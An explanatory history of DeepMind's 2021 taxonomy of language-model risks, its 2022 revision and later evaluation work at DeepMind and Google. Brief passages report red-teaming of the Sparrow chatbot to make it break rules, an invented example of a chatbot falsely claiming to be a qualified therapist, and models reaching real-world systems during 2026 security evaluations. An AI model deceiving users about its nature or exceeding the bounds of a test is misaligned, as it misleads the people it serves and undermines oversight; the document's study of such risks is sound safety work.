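# DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model risks and its influence

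## How DeepMind came to write the paper, 2020 to 2021

On 8 December 2021 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published a long report on the harm that language models could do. Language models are the systems that now run chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks and sorted them into six areas, ranging from discriminatory language to environmental damage. Researchers and policy bodies have since borrowed this taxonomy, extended it and disputed it.

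### Language models and why they grew

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it attaches to every possible next word a number for how likely that word is to follow. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w₁ to w_T are the successive pieces of the text, and each factor is the probability of one piece given all the pieces before it. Developers train the model on batches of existing text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control its predictions, to make the text in that batch a little more probable. The algorithm repeats this a great many times. The trained model produces only probabilities, so a second procedure generates text by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and running the model again.

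This procedure scores a model on how closely it matches its training text, including any insults, stereotypes, private details and mistakes in that text. It does not reward truth or decency. Much of the 2021 taxonomy follows from this.

Training of this kind needs no human labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. Developers could therefore use as much text as they could collect. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, name two other conditions for growth: faster chips, and the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that makes good use of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, released in 2020, worked in much the same way but had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. The larger model also had a new ability. If a user put a few examples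 of a task into the prompt, GPT-3 could often continue the task without having been trained for it.

Researchers had already found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model grows, and GPT-3's results suggested that useful abilities came with the lower error. Other laboratories then built large models of their own. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Some models that use only part of their network at a time had more than a trillion.

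### Earlier work on the risks

DeepMind's paper built on earlier discussions of large language models. On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Participants argued that nobody could list all the uses of such a model in advance, because it accepts any text as input. Some thought that the leading developers might have only six to nine months before others reproduced their results, and participants widely agreed that those developers should use their position to set norms for the field.

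In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper for a March 2021 conference, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the size of language models itself brings harm. The energy used in training burdens the communities least likely to benefit, text from the web overrepresents dominant views, and the datasets become too large for anyone to document. Fluent output also encourages people to see meaning in text that has none behind it. They recommended curating data carefully and pursuing research that does not depend on ever larger models.

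In August 2021 Bommasani and colleagues, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They worried most that every product built on a foundation model would inherit its flaws.

These works supplied many of the individual risks in DeepMind's list. But Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the shorter conference version of the report, that there was still no comprehensive taxonomy to guide the evaluation of a model. Bender and colleagues also ask whether laboratories should keep building larger models, whereas Weidinger and colleagues take it as given that laboratories are building them and ask what could go wrong and who could do something about it.

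A dispute at Google made the Bender paper famous before it was published. Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, co-led the company's ethical AI team. Kahn (2020) reported in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that Google had asked her to withdraw the paper. On 2 December 2020, Gebru announced that the company had forced her out.

Google and Gebru gave different accounts, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports both. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standard for publication, that it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that the team had left only a day for internal review. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after a holiday,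 and she lost access to her company email before she returned. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and on measuring bias, but argued that it was not enough. This weakens Dean's complaint about the literature but does not settle the other points of disagreement.

Within a week, more than 5,300 people, including over 2,200 Google employees, had signed a protest letter, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised to look into the matter. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* recounts that Margaret Mitchell, who also had a leading role in the ethical AI group, later lost that role too.

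There is no good evidence that any of this prompted DeepMind's report. Weidinger and colleagues date the start of their work to autumn 2020, so it was probably under way before the dispute became public. They do cite the Bender paper repeatedly, on exclusionary language, environmental harm and who benefits from the technology.

### The release of 8 December 2021

DeepMind published three papers on language models on the same day. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) introduced them together on the company's website. One presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and another presented the taxonomy. The third described RETRO, which looks up relevant passages in a large database of web pages, books, news and code while it makes its predictions (DeepMind, 2021). The company presented RETRO partly as a response to the risks, since it needed less energy to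 train and made it easier to trace an output to a source.

Gopher was the largest of six models that DeepMind trained to study the effects of size. Rae and colleagues tested the models on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and helped less with logic and mathematics. However, the larger models were also more likely to continue toxic prompts with toxic text.

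In conversation, Gopher could give right and wrong answers in the same confident tone. It answered a string of questions about bacteria mostly correctly and supplied a working Wikipedia link. In another exchange, it named the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open, denied that South America has any French-speaking territory, and then said it had no uncertainty about its answers. These exchanges were useful for listing risks because a user could not tell from the tone which conversation to trust.

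Eleven of the taxonomy's 23 authors also co-wrote the Gopher paper. Gopher dates from December 2020, so for most of the time the group was working on the taxonomy, DeepMind had a model larger than GPT-3, which it did not release to the public. In Gopher's model card, a standard form on which developers record what a model is for and where it fails, Rae and colleagues refer readers to the taxonomy for a fuller discussion of harms and malicious uses. The taxonomy therefore served partly as a risk statement for Gopher, although it covered language models in general.

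In the announcement, Rae and colleagues described a broader purpose for the taxonomy, which was to help experts and the public build a shared overview of the ethical questions, make responsible decisions and exchange ways of dealing with the risks. They said they covered so many risks in one document because working on one in isolation can make another worse. In the report's example, methods that reduce toxic output can make a model work less well for marginalised groups, because filters tend to mistake the way those groups write for abuse.

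According to the announcement, existing tests could not measure some important risks, such as what happens when people believe false information from a model. It also described research on reducing the harms as being at an early stage, even for stereotyping, which researchers had documented well.

### How the authors made the list

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, although the bibliography includes papers from September and October 2021. In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues say only that they collected risks from a wide range of sources and added some from their own experience. They describe the process in more detail in the 2022 version. They first held horizon-scanning workshops with DeepMind researchers. In such workshops, people from different disciplines try to spot problems early, including ones that have not yet occurred. The group then reviewed the literature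 to better understand each risk and check for gaps, reading work in philosophy, political science, gender studies, computer science and AI safety, along with policy papers, news articles and reports by civil society groups. Finally, they grouped the 21 risks by common themes.

This method was a sensible way to cover a broad range of risks, and it let Weidinger and colleagues include harms for which no evidence yet existed. It makes it less clear why some risks were included and others were not. The introduction to the 2022 paper describes the method in a single paragraph, without giving the number of workshops or a rule for including a risk. The choice of participants also mattered a great deal. All 23 authors had a DeepMind affiliation, and three of them also had a university affiliation. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, describing the report as a collaboration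 within their own organisation that needs more perspectives. They planned to bring in outside partners and affected communities afterwards.

They state three aims:

1. to support responsible decisions by organisations that work on language models, by broadening and structuring the discussion of safety and ethics;
2. to contribute to the wider public discussion of the risks and of what to do about them;
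3. to guide research groups that are trying to reduce the risks.

All three are based on "responsible innovation", a term from the social study of technology for the idea that developers should anticipate what their work may do, consult the people it affects, and act on what they learn. The report opens with a reader's guide for a mixed readership, which offers a one-minute route (a single table), a ten-minute route, and separate advice for people who build language models and people who know nothing about them.

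### What the authors left out

Weidinger and colleagues kept the list fairly narrow, and some of its limits later drew criticism. The main limit is that it covers only the risks of operating a language model, not those of training one. It therefore omits the working conditions of the people who label data, hardware supply chains and, apart from brief references, the environmental impact of training. The authors give no reason for this beyond their choice of focus, and point to other literature on each subject.

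The boundary is awkward in places. Many of the listed risks originate in training data, so the taxonomy includes stereotypes that pass from the data into a model's output, but it excludes harm to the workers who prepared the data. For the environmental risk, the problem is that most of the available evidence on energy use concerned training, as Weidinger and colleagues note in the 2022 version. They quote a figure of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Gopher. They expected operation to matter more eventually, partly because Amazon's cloud business claimed that running models accounted for 90% of the demand it saw for machine learning.

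The list also excludes risks that depend on a specific application, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, an example given in the 2022 version. The exception is the general conversational agent, a language model set up to hold a dialogue, which has its own risk area. Leaving out specific applications may be the most consequential exclusion, because DeepMind's own researchers were arguing at the same time that safety depends on the application. Rae and colleagues point out that a dialogue agent should avoid toxic language, while a translation system may have to preserve it to be accurate. If they are right, readers can use a list for language models in general to find possible harms, but not to judge how serious a harm will be in a given product.

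The authors explain that they left out models that combine language with images or robotics because such models need risk assessments of their own, though some of the findings would carry over. They also leave out risks that depend on capabilities "several years in the future" and several large steps beyond what existed in 2021, as well as risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For these, they refer readers to the existing literature on AI safety and existential risk. The limit made sense for a report about the models of its day, but it was bound to become outdated, and several years from 2021 is roughly the present.

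Finally, the authors do not weigh risks against benefits. They say they see "tremendous potential" in the technology, but write that a full ethical evaluation would have to consider both, and that the benefits need a separate analysis of proposed applications. Because the list covers only risks, a laboratory can use it to decide what to test or repair, but not whether a model is worth releasing.

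## The six risk areas and the twenty-one risks

For each of the six areas, Weidinger and colleagues name the mechanism by which harms arise and list the associated risks. They label a risk "observed" if it is a well-documented problem that needs a remedy and tests to measure it, and "anticipated" if more analysis is needed to establish how likely it is and when it would matter. In the 2021 report, eleven risks are observed and ten are anticipated.

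| Area | Mechanism | Observed in 2021 | Anticipated in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust, toxic and oppressive language in its training data | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None |
| II. Information hazards | The model produces private or safety-critical information that its training data contains or implies | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information |
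| III. Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information | Spreading false or misleading information; causing material harm through poor information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal actions | None |
| IV. Malicious uses | People intentionally use the model to cause harm | None | Cheaper and more effective disinformation; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; help with code for cyberattacks, weapons or other malicious use; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
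| V. Human-computer interaction harms | Applications such as conversational agents engage the user directly in conversation | Promoting stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity | Overreliance or unsafe use when people treat the system as human; exploiting users' trust to obtain private information |
| VI. Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications built on the model benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from operating models; unequal access to benefits because of hardware, software or skills | Greater inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative economies |

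The mechanism given for area VI explains inequality but not energy use. Some risks could also belong to more than one area. For example, one scenario under information hazards has a user asking which members of parliament would be most open to a bribe, which is clearly also a malicious use.

The list does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. The labels "observed" and "anticipated" describe only the state of the evidence, so an observed risk may be much milder than an anticipated one. For example, the female persona of many voice assistants is an observed risk, while help with cyberattacks is an anticipated one. A laboratory that can work on only a few of the risks would need other criteria for choosing them.

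### Stereotypes and leaked data

The evidence for stereotyping was already extensive in 2021. In one test that Weidinger and colleagues cite, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" to "money" in 5%. This is a representational harm, one that demeans or misrepresents a group. An allocational harm is an unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources, and it occurs only when someone uses the system to make a decision. The report's example is a recruitment tool that learned from Amazon's past hiring and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Developers corrected for such terms, but the tool kept favouring men, and the company abandoned it.

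Some stereotypes appear only across many outputs. A story with a male villain is fine on its own, but a model that never writes a female villain has a bias that no single story can show.

Models leak private information because they memorise some of their training text. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2 without special prompts estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were copied word for word from the training data, and some of these contained personal details. In South Korea, the chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a class action against its developer.

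Inferring private information is a separate problem. A model might work out someone's religion or sexual orientation from patterns in other people's data, so removing that person's details from the training set would not prevent the inference. Even a wrong guess can do harm if an employer or government agency acts on it.

### False information and the 99% argument

A model trained only on true statements can still produce falsehoods. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which resembles both and may be false. Truth can also depend on who is speaking, where and when, and the training text often leaves this out. They conclude that larger models alone would not fully solve the problem.

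They also argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to come to rely on it. They give no calculation, but the reasoning can be set out as a simple product:

expected harm = n × (1 − a) × r × s

Here n is the number of questions people ask, a is the share of answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that people act on without checking, and s is the average damage when they do. Suppose people ask two models 1,000 questions each, and the weaker model gives 500 wrong answers while the stronger one gives 10. If people distrust the weaker model and act on only 1% of its errors, five errors cause damage. If they trust the stronger model and act on 90% of its errors, nine errors cause damage.

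In this invented example, errors fall fiftyfold between the two models, so the argument holds only if use, reliance and stakes together grow more than fiftyfold. It also depends on people being able to judge a model's overall quality but not spot its individual mistakes, and on nobody else checking the answers before they do harm. Weidinger and colleagues offer no experiment to support any of this, and they introduce the claim with the word "arguably".

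The argument is much weaker for later improvements. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts errors to a fifth. If people already act on most of what the 95% model tells them, their reliance cannot grow fivefold, so the better model will do less harm unless they use it far more often or for more serious matters. The argument works best when a model that hardly anyone trusts becomes one that most people trust. It also leaves out the good done by the 990 correct answers, in keeping with the report's decision not to weigh benefits.

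### Misuse, conversation and work

In 2021, all four malicious uses were still anticipated rather than observed, although researchers had already shown that some of them were technically possible. A college student used GPT-3 to write a blog post, with little or no editing, that reached first place on Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. However, Weidinger and colleagues note that some experts expected hiring writers to remain cheaper for propagandists than using a model. Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest danger might be that generated text could create a false impression of what most people believe. Automated submissions had already swamped a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, without the help of large language models.

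The main worry about conversational agents was that people would treat them as human. In the report's invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy or a friend, and the agent replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. In a 2012 experiment, people who knew they were talking to a machine still responded socially to more human-like chatbots and found their information more credible. If that holds for newer systems, telling users that they are talking to an AI will not be enough to prevent this. Some people may even confide more in a machine because they do not expect it to judge them.

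"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" describes widespread unemployment as unlikely in the short to medium term. It puts more weight on the risk that automation will create a few well-paid jobs in research and many poorly paid ones checking a model's output. The US government projected fewer customer service workers by 2029 but rapidly growing demand for translators. Much of the evidence on job quality came from industrial robots, which had made some warehouse and factory work safer but also faster and more tightly controlled. It is uncertain how much of this applies to office work.

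### Where risks arise and how to reduce them

After the list, Weidinger and colleagues describe six points of origin, the stages at which risks arise:

- **Training data:** the choice of text affects how much biased, toxic or private material the model learns.
- **Robustness:** a model may or may not reveal the private information it has memorised.
- **Structure and training process:** learning to predict text is a poor way of learning to separate true statements from false ones.
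- **Computing cost:** the size of the model and the scale of its use determine its environmental impact.
- **Intentional use:** some harms occur only when someone applies the model to a particular task, such as surveillance.
- **Access to applications:** languages, prices and equipment affect who benefits.

This part of the report does not explain what causes the harms of conversing with a language model, although the abstract attributes them partly to training objectives and product design.

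The origin of a risk is only a partial guide to fixing it, because a later step may be easier to change. For example, developers can remove private data before training, or train with differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from the trained model. They can also restrict who uses the finished model and for what. The paper recommends combining such measures. It also lists broader remedies, including regulation, projects that involve affected communities, better benchmarks, limited release, changes in research priorities and product design.

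Some problems are small enough for one company to solve. For example, a product team can stop giving its assistant a submissive female persona. The harm from misinformation also depends on how well public debate can withstand it, so *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* calls for governments and civil society to be involved. It still places much of the responsibility on the organisations that build the models, because few outsiders had the access, skill or computing power to study them.

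*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* urges developers to consider the risks together, again using toxicity filters as an example. The filters make mistakes particularly often with African American English, so if developers delete everything that is flagged, the model trains on less of that dialect and may handle it less well. Blocking sensitive topics can also do harm. A model that does not complete a sentence about the Holocaust may avoid hateful text, but it also leaves out history that people need to know. Even saving energy can backfire if developers use the savings to train larger models.

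The same remedy can also address more than one risk. Careful selection of training data, for example, may reduce both toxic language and privacy leaks. This is a good reason to keep a broad list, but the report gives no method for deciding what to do when two aims conflict. The report acknowledges that someone must also decide when a model is safe enough for a given use, and that people will disagree about the threshold.

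### What changed in the 2022 version

The peer-reviewed version appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Weidinger and colleagues renamed area I "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and area VI "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms" in this version. They also made the paper more practical by giving each observed risk its own account of the evidence and possible mitigations. The anticipated risks get shorter descriptions.

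Three labels changed, at least in part:

- **Disinformation** moved from anticipated to observed.
- **Unequal access to benefits** moved from observed to anticipated.
- **Leaking sensitive information** became observed, while inferring it remained anticipated. The 2021 report had treated the two as a single anticipated risk.

New evidence supported the change on leaks. A coding tool based on GPT-3 had disclosed working access keys for software services. The other two changes are harder to explain. Most of the evidence for disinformation, including the student's blog post, was already in the 2021 report. For unequal access, both versions cite the same paper by Bender and colleagues. The labels therefore depended partly on what counted as a real harm rather than a demonstration.

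"Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models" (2022) still gives twenty-one risks in its abstract, but its headings add up to twenty. It merges two pairs of risks from the 2021 list and separates manipulation by human-like agents from the exploitation of users' trust. The 2021 list is therefore the right one for comparing later work with "the 21 risks."

### How three of the forecasts have held up

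Of the three risks considered here, help with cyberattacks is the clearest test of the taxonomy's predictions, because in 2021 it was only anticipated and it has since occurred. At the time, people still had to correct the code that models wrote. Weidinger and colleagues expected this need to shrink and thought malicious code might become cheaper to produce.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without up-to-date security fixes. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen comparably. Experts had still not observed such a rise on 3 November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,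 warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September. The rise was probably slow to appear in the evidence because incidents take time to report and investigate. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents. The agents were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin gives no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear.

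The 2021 forecast was right about the direction and the importance of cost. It focused on writing malicious code, whereas the 2026 warning is mostly about finding and exploiting existing weaknesses at scale. The paper came closer to that warning in its discussion of information hazards, where it suggested that a model might reveal software flaws programmers had discussed online.

In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues' preferred remedy was to limit access to models and monitor their use. That advice has proved less sound. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the recent attacks largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and a developer cannot monitor how people use a model that they run on their own computers.

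The taxonomy also has no category for unintended cyber incidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, as Martin reported in September. The taxonomy lists cyberattacks under malicious use, which requires a person who means to cause harm, and it leaves capabilities that were several years away to other work.

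False information needs a different test, because it was already an observed risk in 2021. It was unclear then whether larger models would fix the problem, and the 2021 report cites a study in which they did worse on false claims. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues reported that larger models did better on factual questions overall but remained unreliable on common misconceptions and on questions that required common sense. They also described systems that look up sources before answering, which weakens the argument that a model can know only the patterns in its training text. The 99% argument is harder to check, because accuracy scores for newer models are not enough without evidence of how often people act on wrong answers and how serious the consequences are.

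Neither version has a separate entry for emotional reliance on chatbots. The taxonomy does describe several of the conditions for it, including companionship agents, users who confide in a machine, and products that encourage excessive use. Its example is even a lonely person looking for a friend, but the concern is mainly that such a person would overestimate the agent's competence or give away private information. Someone can become dependent on a chatbot while understanding its limits and keeping personal details private, and a developer working through the 21 risks one by one could easily miss this reliance.

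## From a list of risks to ways of testing for them, 2022 to 2026

Finding out whether a particular model poses a listed risk takes tests, and in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues admitted that tests existed for only some areas of their taxonomy. They called for more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or prompts with a method for scoring the answers. They also wanted researchers to study how people behave with chatbots and to use ethnography, which means observing people as they use a system in its normal setting. Their example of ethnography was a study of predictive policing tools in the New Delhi police. DeepMind's next steps dealt only with text, and the study of users and society came later.

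### Testing and correcting text

In 2022, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, looked at what existing benchmarks measured. Ten of the twelve authors had also worked on the taxonomy. Their advice to anyone designing a benchmark amounts to six questions:

1. What exactly is the harm?
2. Does the test measure demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair access to resources, or worse performance for a group?
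3. Can a single output do the harm, or does the harm appear only across many outputs?
4. How do the surrounding text, the application and the culture affect the harm?
5. Who suffers: the people the text mentions, its readers, the person it seems to come from, or society at large?
6. Which demographic groups does the test compare?

The question about surrounding text matters because many benchmarks score single sentences. A demand that "they" all be killed sounds toxic by itself, but not if the previous sentence was about buggy computer experiments.

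Rauh and colleagues then applied these questions to 17 benchmarks. Only four tested for harm from single outputs, and only those four covered harm to readers. None directly measured whether anyone lost a job, a loan or another opportunity. A model could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks and still harm its users.

DeepMind also tried to train some of the harms out of a model. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, a research chatbot that could look up evidence with Google Search. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Human raters each received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. A second model learned to predict these judgements, and the researchers used its predictions, along with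 people's preferences between answers, to reward Sparrow during training.

Glaese and colleagues took candidate risks for the rules from three of the taxonomy's six areas: discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. They wanted harms that a short written rule could describe and that this kind of training could reduce, which ruled out environmental harm, for example. They turned to other research on online abuse and microaggressions for more precise definitions, and consulted a company lawyer about rules on legal, financial and medical advice.

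When study participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, far less often than with the versions used for comparison. This rate does not measure how often Sparrow would have broken a rule in ordinary use. The evidence Sparrow found supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time.

The training improved rule-following but could make bias across many answers worse, because the rules applied to one conversation at a time. The model that never writes a female villain presents the same problem, because a rater who sees only one story has nothing to object to.

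### Three layers of testing

Benchmarks and rules of this kind cover what a model writes, but the harm also depends on who reads it and what they do next. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (October 2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed testing at three layers: the system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its impact on wider systems such as society, the economy and the environment. They call the approach sociotechnical because it considers the technology together with the people and institutions that use it.

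The idea comes from safety engineering, and Weidinger and colleagues rely especially on the work of Nancy Leveson. Industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine a process part by part, work out how each part could fail, and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole. This suited tightly controlled settings but suits software much less well, because people can use software in so many ways that danger may arise from how the parts interact even when no single part has failed. Leveson proposed studying the whole system, including its users, and Weidinger and colleagues wanted AI developers to do the same.

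Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers can check a system's claims against Wikipedia or use TruthfulQA, a benchmark for false answers that models learn by imitating people. But accuracy alone is not enough to predict harm. A fake video of a cat scuba diving will fool almost nobody, while a realistic fake of police brutality before an election might fool many people. They therefore suggest that testers also measure how believable an output is and how much it matters to public life. Both are hard to score. Critics have found that some automatic measures of image quality match human judgement poorly, and what counts as newsworthy varies from place to place.

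Testing at the human interaction layer always requires human participants. Researchers can test whether people believe generated falsehoods, whether reading them changes people's opinions, and whether a remedy backfires. Earlier research suggests that if a platform labels some content as fake, people may become more likely to believe unlabeled content. Weidinger and colleagues wanted researchers to check whether labels on AI-generated content have the same effect.

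To assess systemic impact, researchers might track public trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic material is circulating. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Such comparisons can help separate the effect of AI from other changes, but they are possible only after release, when some damage may already have happened. Researchers can make forecasts and run small trials earlier, but these are less certain, and a small trial may miss effects that appear only when millions of people use a system.

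The product used earlier to examine the 99% argument helps explain why one layer is not enough. Capability tests estimate only one of its four terms, the error rate. Researchers need experiments with users to estimate how often people act on errors, and evidence from real use to estimate the number of questions and the average damage. The best argument for studying society separately seems to be that even the full product leaves out harms that do not come from individual errors, such as people losing faith in genuine evidence because they know how easy it is to fake.

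Weidinger and colleagues stress that the layers overlap and that testers can work on all three at once. They say that combining the results gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they do not explain how to weigh the results against each other. If a new model makes fewer mistakes and its users check its output less, a developer following the framework would measure both changes but still have to decide whether the model had become safer.

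### A revised list of harms

The group needed a list of risks before it could find out which tests for them existed. Weidinger and colleagues describe their list as a synthesis of several taxonomies, including ones for audio and for image generators, rather than a new research contribution. Still, its six areas closely follow those of the 2021 taxonomy.

| 2021 area | 2023 area | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
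| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Representation and toxicity | Stereotypes and exclusionary norms become one entry |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | Leaking and inferring private information become one entry |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Loss of trust and pollution of public information get their own entries |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Defamation gets an entry; surveillance and censorship no longer have one |
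| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | New entries cover using someone's likeness or work without consent |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Exploitation of data workers gets an entry; environmental damage includes developing a model |

The detailed version also has 21 entries, though not the same 21. It fills some gaps in the original by adding the low pay of data labelers and their exposure to disturbing material. Its definition of overreliance covers emotional dependence on a model, although its example is the loss of skills such as critical thinking.

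The other large addition is images, sound and video. Weidinger and colleagues expected these to give familiar risks new forms rather than create new areas of risk. In one of their examples, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless next to a picture of a skunk but may be harassment next to a picture of a group of people. Testing the caption and the picture separately would not reveal the problem.

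### What the survey found

The co-authors and reviewers collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. An evaluation could be a dataset with a way of scoring the results, or a method such as a user experiment or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Each had to come from a publication that reported results for a generative AI system. The group sorted the evaluations by the kind of output tested, the area of harm and the layer, and made the collection public.

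They found three gaps:

- **Coverage:** there were few or no evaluations for several risks, especially in information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.
- **Context:** most evaluations tested capabilities, and few examined users or wider effects.
- **Type of output:** 75% of all evaluations tested text. Only four tested audio, and the group found none for video.

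Even the best-studied harms had thin coverage. The collection included 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 60 covered only text, and 17% dealt with the link between gender and occupation. Few discrimination tests covered traits other than binary gender and skin colour, such as age, disability, religion or social class.

The tests are this narrow partly because developers reuse them. Winogender and Winobias began as tests of whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general measures of bias in text, and the same focus on gender and jobs then spread to tests of image generators. Reuse saves time, but a test may not measure the right thing in a new setting. For example, developers usually train hate speech classifiers on messages between people, and there is little data on how hate speech arises between a person and an AI system.

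A test can also be faulty from the start. Earlier researchers had found that one measure of harmful stereotypes counted innocuous word pairs, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". So the number of tests in an area is a poor guide to how well anyone can assess its risks.

The survey may have missed work from other fields or in other languages because the group gathered evaluations it already knew about. It also excluded companies' unpublished tests. The overall pattern therefore matters more than the exact counts. A few missing papers could easily overturn the finding that no test for video existed, though not the finding that most tests concerned text.

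Weidinger and colleagues suggest some quick ways to narrow the gaps. Developers can transcribe speech and apply a text benchmark, though a transcript loses sarcasm and doesn't show whether a recording imitates a real person's voice. They can also have one AI model assess another. This is fast and spares human raters from disturbing material, but two models of the same family may miss the same problems.

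### Who should do the testing

Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for capability tests because developers know the most about the system and have the most control over it. Companies that build products are best placed to study users. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact because they have specialist knowledge and can follow effects for years. These duties overlap, and one company may build both the model and the product.

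This division is practical, but outsiders may struggle to do their part. Weidinger and colleagues point out that companies hold much of the data on how people use AI. Without that data, a government could notice a change in society and still not know how much AI had contributed.

They also want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Developers who run the same benchmark every week will tend to improve the score, whether or not the model becomes safer. Finally, they argue that a company should be prepared to delay a release, or withdraw a system already in use, in response to test results.

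Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation has limits. Testers will not look for harms they have not imagined, and a general-purpose system has no fixed set of users or tasks to test. Small effects spread over many people are hard to detect. For example, people suspected a link between social media and eating disorders in teenagers long before there was evidence for it. Testing itself is sometimes harmful, for instance when researchers must collect sensitive personal details to compare groups. Every test also involves a judgement about which harms matter and how much of them is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues want legitimate public or expert processes to set those thresholds, which leaves the most contentious decision outside the framework.

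### What Google reports about its own models

In April 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research described the company's own testing in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. They argued that similar methods and institutions can address both established and emerging harms, so the people who work on each should cooperate. They also called for faster progress in the science of evaluation and for standards based on it. Weidinger and colleagues had similarly hoped in 2023 that their framework would bring together researchers who study present-day harms and those who study extreme risks.

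The company's published safety work has nevertheless developed along two tracks, the model cards that accompany each release and the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the framework's first version to 17 May 2024 and its latest, version 3.1, to 17 April 2026. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe its purpose as identifying and reducing severe risks from advanced models. The framework therefore selects harms by severity, while the taxonomy includes harms of any size and sorts them by kind. For example, a chatbot that slightly favours men in millions of answers clearly falls within the taxonomy but fits poorly into the framework.

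The framework does take some account of context. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes looking for situations in which the model could help an attacker enough to cause severe additional harm. Google based its estimates on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own judgement, and it calls them highly uncertain. This resembles the forecasting that Weidinger and colleagues put in the systemic impact layer, such as modelling how a new biological hazard might spread, but Google applies it here to catastrophic misuse, not to jobs, public trust or the environment.
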